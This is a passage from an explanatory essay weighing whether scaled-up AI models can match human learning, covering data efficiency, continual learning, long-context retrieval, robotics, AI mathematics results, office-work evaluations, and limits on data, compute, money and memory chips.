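A bigger network needs fewer examples to reach the same loss, but size alone will not close a gap like that. By Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling formula, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has an avoidable loss of 0.156 nats per token. A network with unlimited parameters would reach the same loss when

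2,085 / *D*^0.366 = 0.156

which gives *D* ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 tokens. Chinchilla used 1.4 × 10^12, so unlimited storage would have saved about six sevenths of the text, where matching a child would take a saving of 99.999 per cent. The formula describes one family of training methods, so a better method could do what a bigger network can't, and this is the critics' point.

The BabyLM competition, which limited entrants to 100 million words of training data, gives some idea of what better methods can do. On tests of grammar and basic understanding, the best entries beat a model trained on trillions of words. But grammar is a very small part of what a speaker knows, and none of the entries had anything like a thirteen-year-old's general knowledge or judgment.

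LeCun does the comparison in bytes and gets the opposite result. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours:

20 × 10^6 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 10^15 bytes

The text used to train a large model at the time came to about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. By this measure, children have far more data than machines, and machines lack the right kind of experience. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason well, so the amount of visual data can't be the main explanation.

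Evolution could explain why people learn some skills from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever noted that people inherit excellent vision, and that at five he could probably already recognize cars well enough to drive. He thought mathematics and programming were better evidence of general learning ability, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from relatively few examples. He inferred that the brain has a better general learning method than current models have, not just more built-in knowledge.

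Those who expect scale to work can answer that the comparison should begin after training, because training on text prepared the model as evolution and childhood prepared the teenager. The fair test would then be how fast each picks up something new. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small interactive games that come without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their scores depend on how many actions they take compared with people. Humans could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

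In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9 per cent. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which according to MindStudio lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapted setup and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results reported in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup.

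| ARC-AGI-3 result | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that current methods cannot learn new things quickly. The rise took eight months and, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, required no new principle. But the test uses small, tidy worlds that a developer can imitate in training once the format is public. MindStudio reports that ARC Prize called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that saturating the test does not prove general intelligence.

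### Learning that lasts

A model that works out the rules of a game in one conversation has usually lost them by the next, because its parameters don't change. Everything it learned was in the text of the conversation, which it doesn't keep. Sutton finds it absurd to say that something that has stopped learning has the expertise of a PhD.

Each parameter contributes to many abilities, so adjusting the whole network to fit one new example damages what it had already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training avoids it by mixing examples of every kind. Sequoia Capital's interviewers raised the case of Cursor, a company that keeps updating the model behind its programming tool. Javed answered that Cursor collects data from large numbers of users and trains on all of it together. Someone who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific has only a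 single stream of experience, and adjusting the whole network to fit that stream destroys the model's earlier knowledge.

Networks can also lose their ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. It was right 89 per cent of the time on an early task but only 77 per cent on the last, about as good as a network with no intermediate layers. Sutton thinks that training gradually uses up the variety in a network's random starting parameters.

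He calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes a cure with two parts. First, the system learns a separate step size for each parameter, so that most parameters barely change when a new example arrives and old knowledge survives. Second, the system keeps adding new units with random parameters, and training determines which are useful. His group has tested the second part on small networks. No one has published results for either part at the size of a leading language model, and Javed says a developer would have to train such a model from scratch, because it must learn how to learn along with everything else.

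Most developers rely on a simpler arrangement, in which the parameters hold general skills and the model reads anything recent or personal as text before it answers. A model can write notes to itself and search them later, and so remember a user's habits for years. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from keeping its own reasoning, which shows how much this arrangement can do, even though it changes only what the model reads. It is less clear whether notes are enough for skills. Javed mentioned people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. After two or three years of practice, some learn to walk again by watching their feet, which no written instruction could have taught them.

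### Finding the right memory

Notes only help if the model can find the right one when it needs it. Shannon had listed quick retrieval by many routes among the brain's advantages, and language models were poor at it until recently. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared no words with it. For example, a model might read that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, then be asked which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of such questions correctly when the text was short, but only 69.7 per cent when it had 32,000 tokens.

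A simplified calculation shows why length hurts, and why the damage may be limited. A Transformer gives every earlier token a score for relevance, and the tokens then share its attention in proportion to the exponential of their scores. If one token is relevant and *n* others all score lower by the same margin *s*, the relevant one gets a share of

*e*^*s* / (*e*^*s* + *n*)

To get half the attention, it needs a margin of ln *n*, which is 10.4 for a text of 32,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. Thirty times as much text therefore requires a margin only a third larger, which more training could plausibly supply.

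Later results support the same conclusion. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), Anthropic reported on a test in which a model has to pick out one of eight nearly identical items from about a million tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent, while Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier, scored 18.5. Of all the alleged deficits, this one looks least like a missing principle. But a score of 76 per cent is still a serious weakness in a machine that depends on its notes for everything it has learned since training, and the test only measures finding an item on request, which is easier than recalling it unprompted.

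### Contact with the physical world

The robotics chapter of the AAAI (2025) report opens by claiming that intelligence arises from the interaction of a body with a real environment. On this view, a system that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act, because it never sees the effects of its own actions. It learns which things occur together, whereas a robot can push something and see what happens. The chapter concedes, however, that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes, and it finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to building robots with human abilities.

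Language models have become better at acting than that chapter suggests. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis let general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be between about 50 and 70 per cent. A person would expect to do much better at everyday tasks, but OpenAI built the model mainly for language and computer work. Specialized systems do better in narrower settings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success.

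Sequoia Capital's interviewers offered Sutton self-driving cars as a counterexample, since several newer companies train them mainly in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it takes to build the simulation and correct it whenever it turns out to differ from the road. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen when the car drives. Both sides can point to Waymo, which has the most driverless experience. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That same month, California barred them from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure. A machine can evidently be safer than people on average and still fail in a situation that few people would misjudge, as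 one would expect if it had enough data but generalized badly from it.

### Famous theorems and ordinary office work

In 2026, AI models solved many problems that nobody had solved before, the kind on which they should do worst if they could only recombine what they had read. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying enough cases, so most were proofs. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

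This refutes the idea that language models can't produce new knowledge. Sutton's answer keeps most of his position intact. He says that in mathematics and Go the machine already has an exact description of its world, because the rules determine what each step leads to, and in mathematics a program such as Lean can check the step. He thinks machines still lack the ability to learn such a description from experience and then plan with it. Mathematics also provides unlimited practice with definitive feedback, so it suits reinforcement learning better than almost any other kind of work.

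AI models have done less well on work where feedback is uncertain. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by hand as it would an employee's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the first round as "not yet". The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the marks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A second round included newer models, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none met the standard for employees on any task. Models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

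Hong and colleagues explain why ordinary benchmarks make models look more capable. Test designers usually want to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and they choose tasks that are easy to grade. Some developers also train for the test, as a school might. Sutskever gave Patel much the same explanation.

The two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but on the staff tasks Fable averaged about 82 per cent and Astra 65. If the rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points over its previous version and Astra gained nothing. An idea missing from all current models should hold them back to a similar degree, so a difference this large suggests that much of the shortfall depends on how a company trains its model. Strengths also differ by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*,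 found that the earlier Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming.

A model can also fail every task while meeting 82 per cent of the requirements. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model meets each of them 82 per cent of the time, independently, it will meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would meet all ten 60 per cent of the time. As with Schaeffer's five-digit sums, steady improvement on the parts could produce sudden success on the whole. Epoch AI's Anson Ho expected something like this when he tried to automate his own job in February. Models failed all of his tasks, but he forecast that they would no longer do so by the end of the decade.

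Some improvements have come much faster. Mantell and Stewart note that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI, if that means matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He admits that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and therefore most actual jobs. He also writes that the model's remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

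### How much further can scaling go?

Sutskever forecast that a machine that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Until someone finds the idea he is looking for, or shows that it is unnecessary, progress depends partly on how much more text, electricity, money and memory developers can get.

Text is the tightest limit for the original recipe. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate, a model with ten trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens, so one or two further increases in model size would exhaust the supply. Developers have responded with reinforcement learning, which needs problems instead of text, and with synthetic data, which is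 text or practice tasks that programs produce.

Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that any program that generates it describes a small world, and the real one is immensely larger. Javed asked who would produce the data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echoes as a bat does, somebody would first have to understand the problem well enough to write the right examples. A drone that learned from its own flights would not need that expert. This objection is weaker where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of programming, because the supply of useful practice there is practically unlimited.

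Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, would be possible by 2030, with power and chip production as the main constraints. Their estimate did not account for voter opposition to data centres. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026).

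A brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sutton and Javed want to run a trillion-parameter mind on the same power. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than that. But he thinks cheaper, more efficient hardware and the right algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years. Sutton expects hardware to improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needed 2,000 watts now would be good enough. Javed says large companies are unlikely to try, because a new method will at first do worse than the old one, and a company that depends on its current product can't accept worse performance.

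The rates given earlier imply a financial limit. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would be followed by one costing $38 billion in three years and one costing $1.4 trillion in six. No company could pay for the last of these, so growth at the present rate has to end within a few years unless AI itself raises incomes enormously. The strain is already visible at Anthropic, which had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal thirteen years of revenue. The Bank of England warned later that month that borrowing for AI was adding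 to the risks in the financial system.

Memory, the resource Turing expected engineers to supply, ran short in 2026. At sixteen bits per parameter, LLaMA-3.1-405B needs 810 gigabytes of fast memory just to store its parameters, which would take 26 of the best graphics cards for home computers. AI companies run many copies of models like this at once. According to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and fixed AI orders now take up about half of the world's capacity for making memory chips (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 than the year before. Manufacturers can build more factories, but these take years, and in the meantime a method that needed less memory for the same ability would be very valuable.
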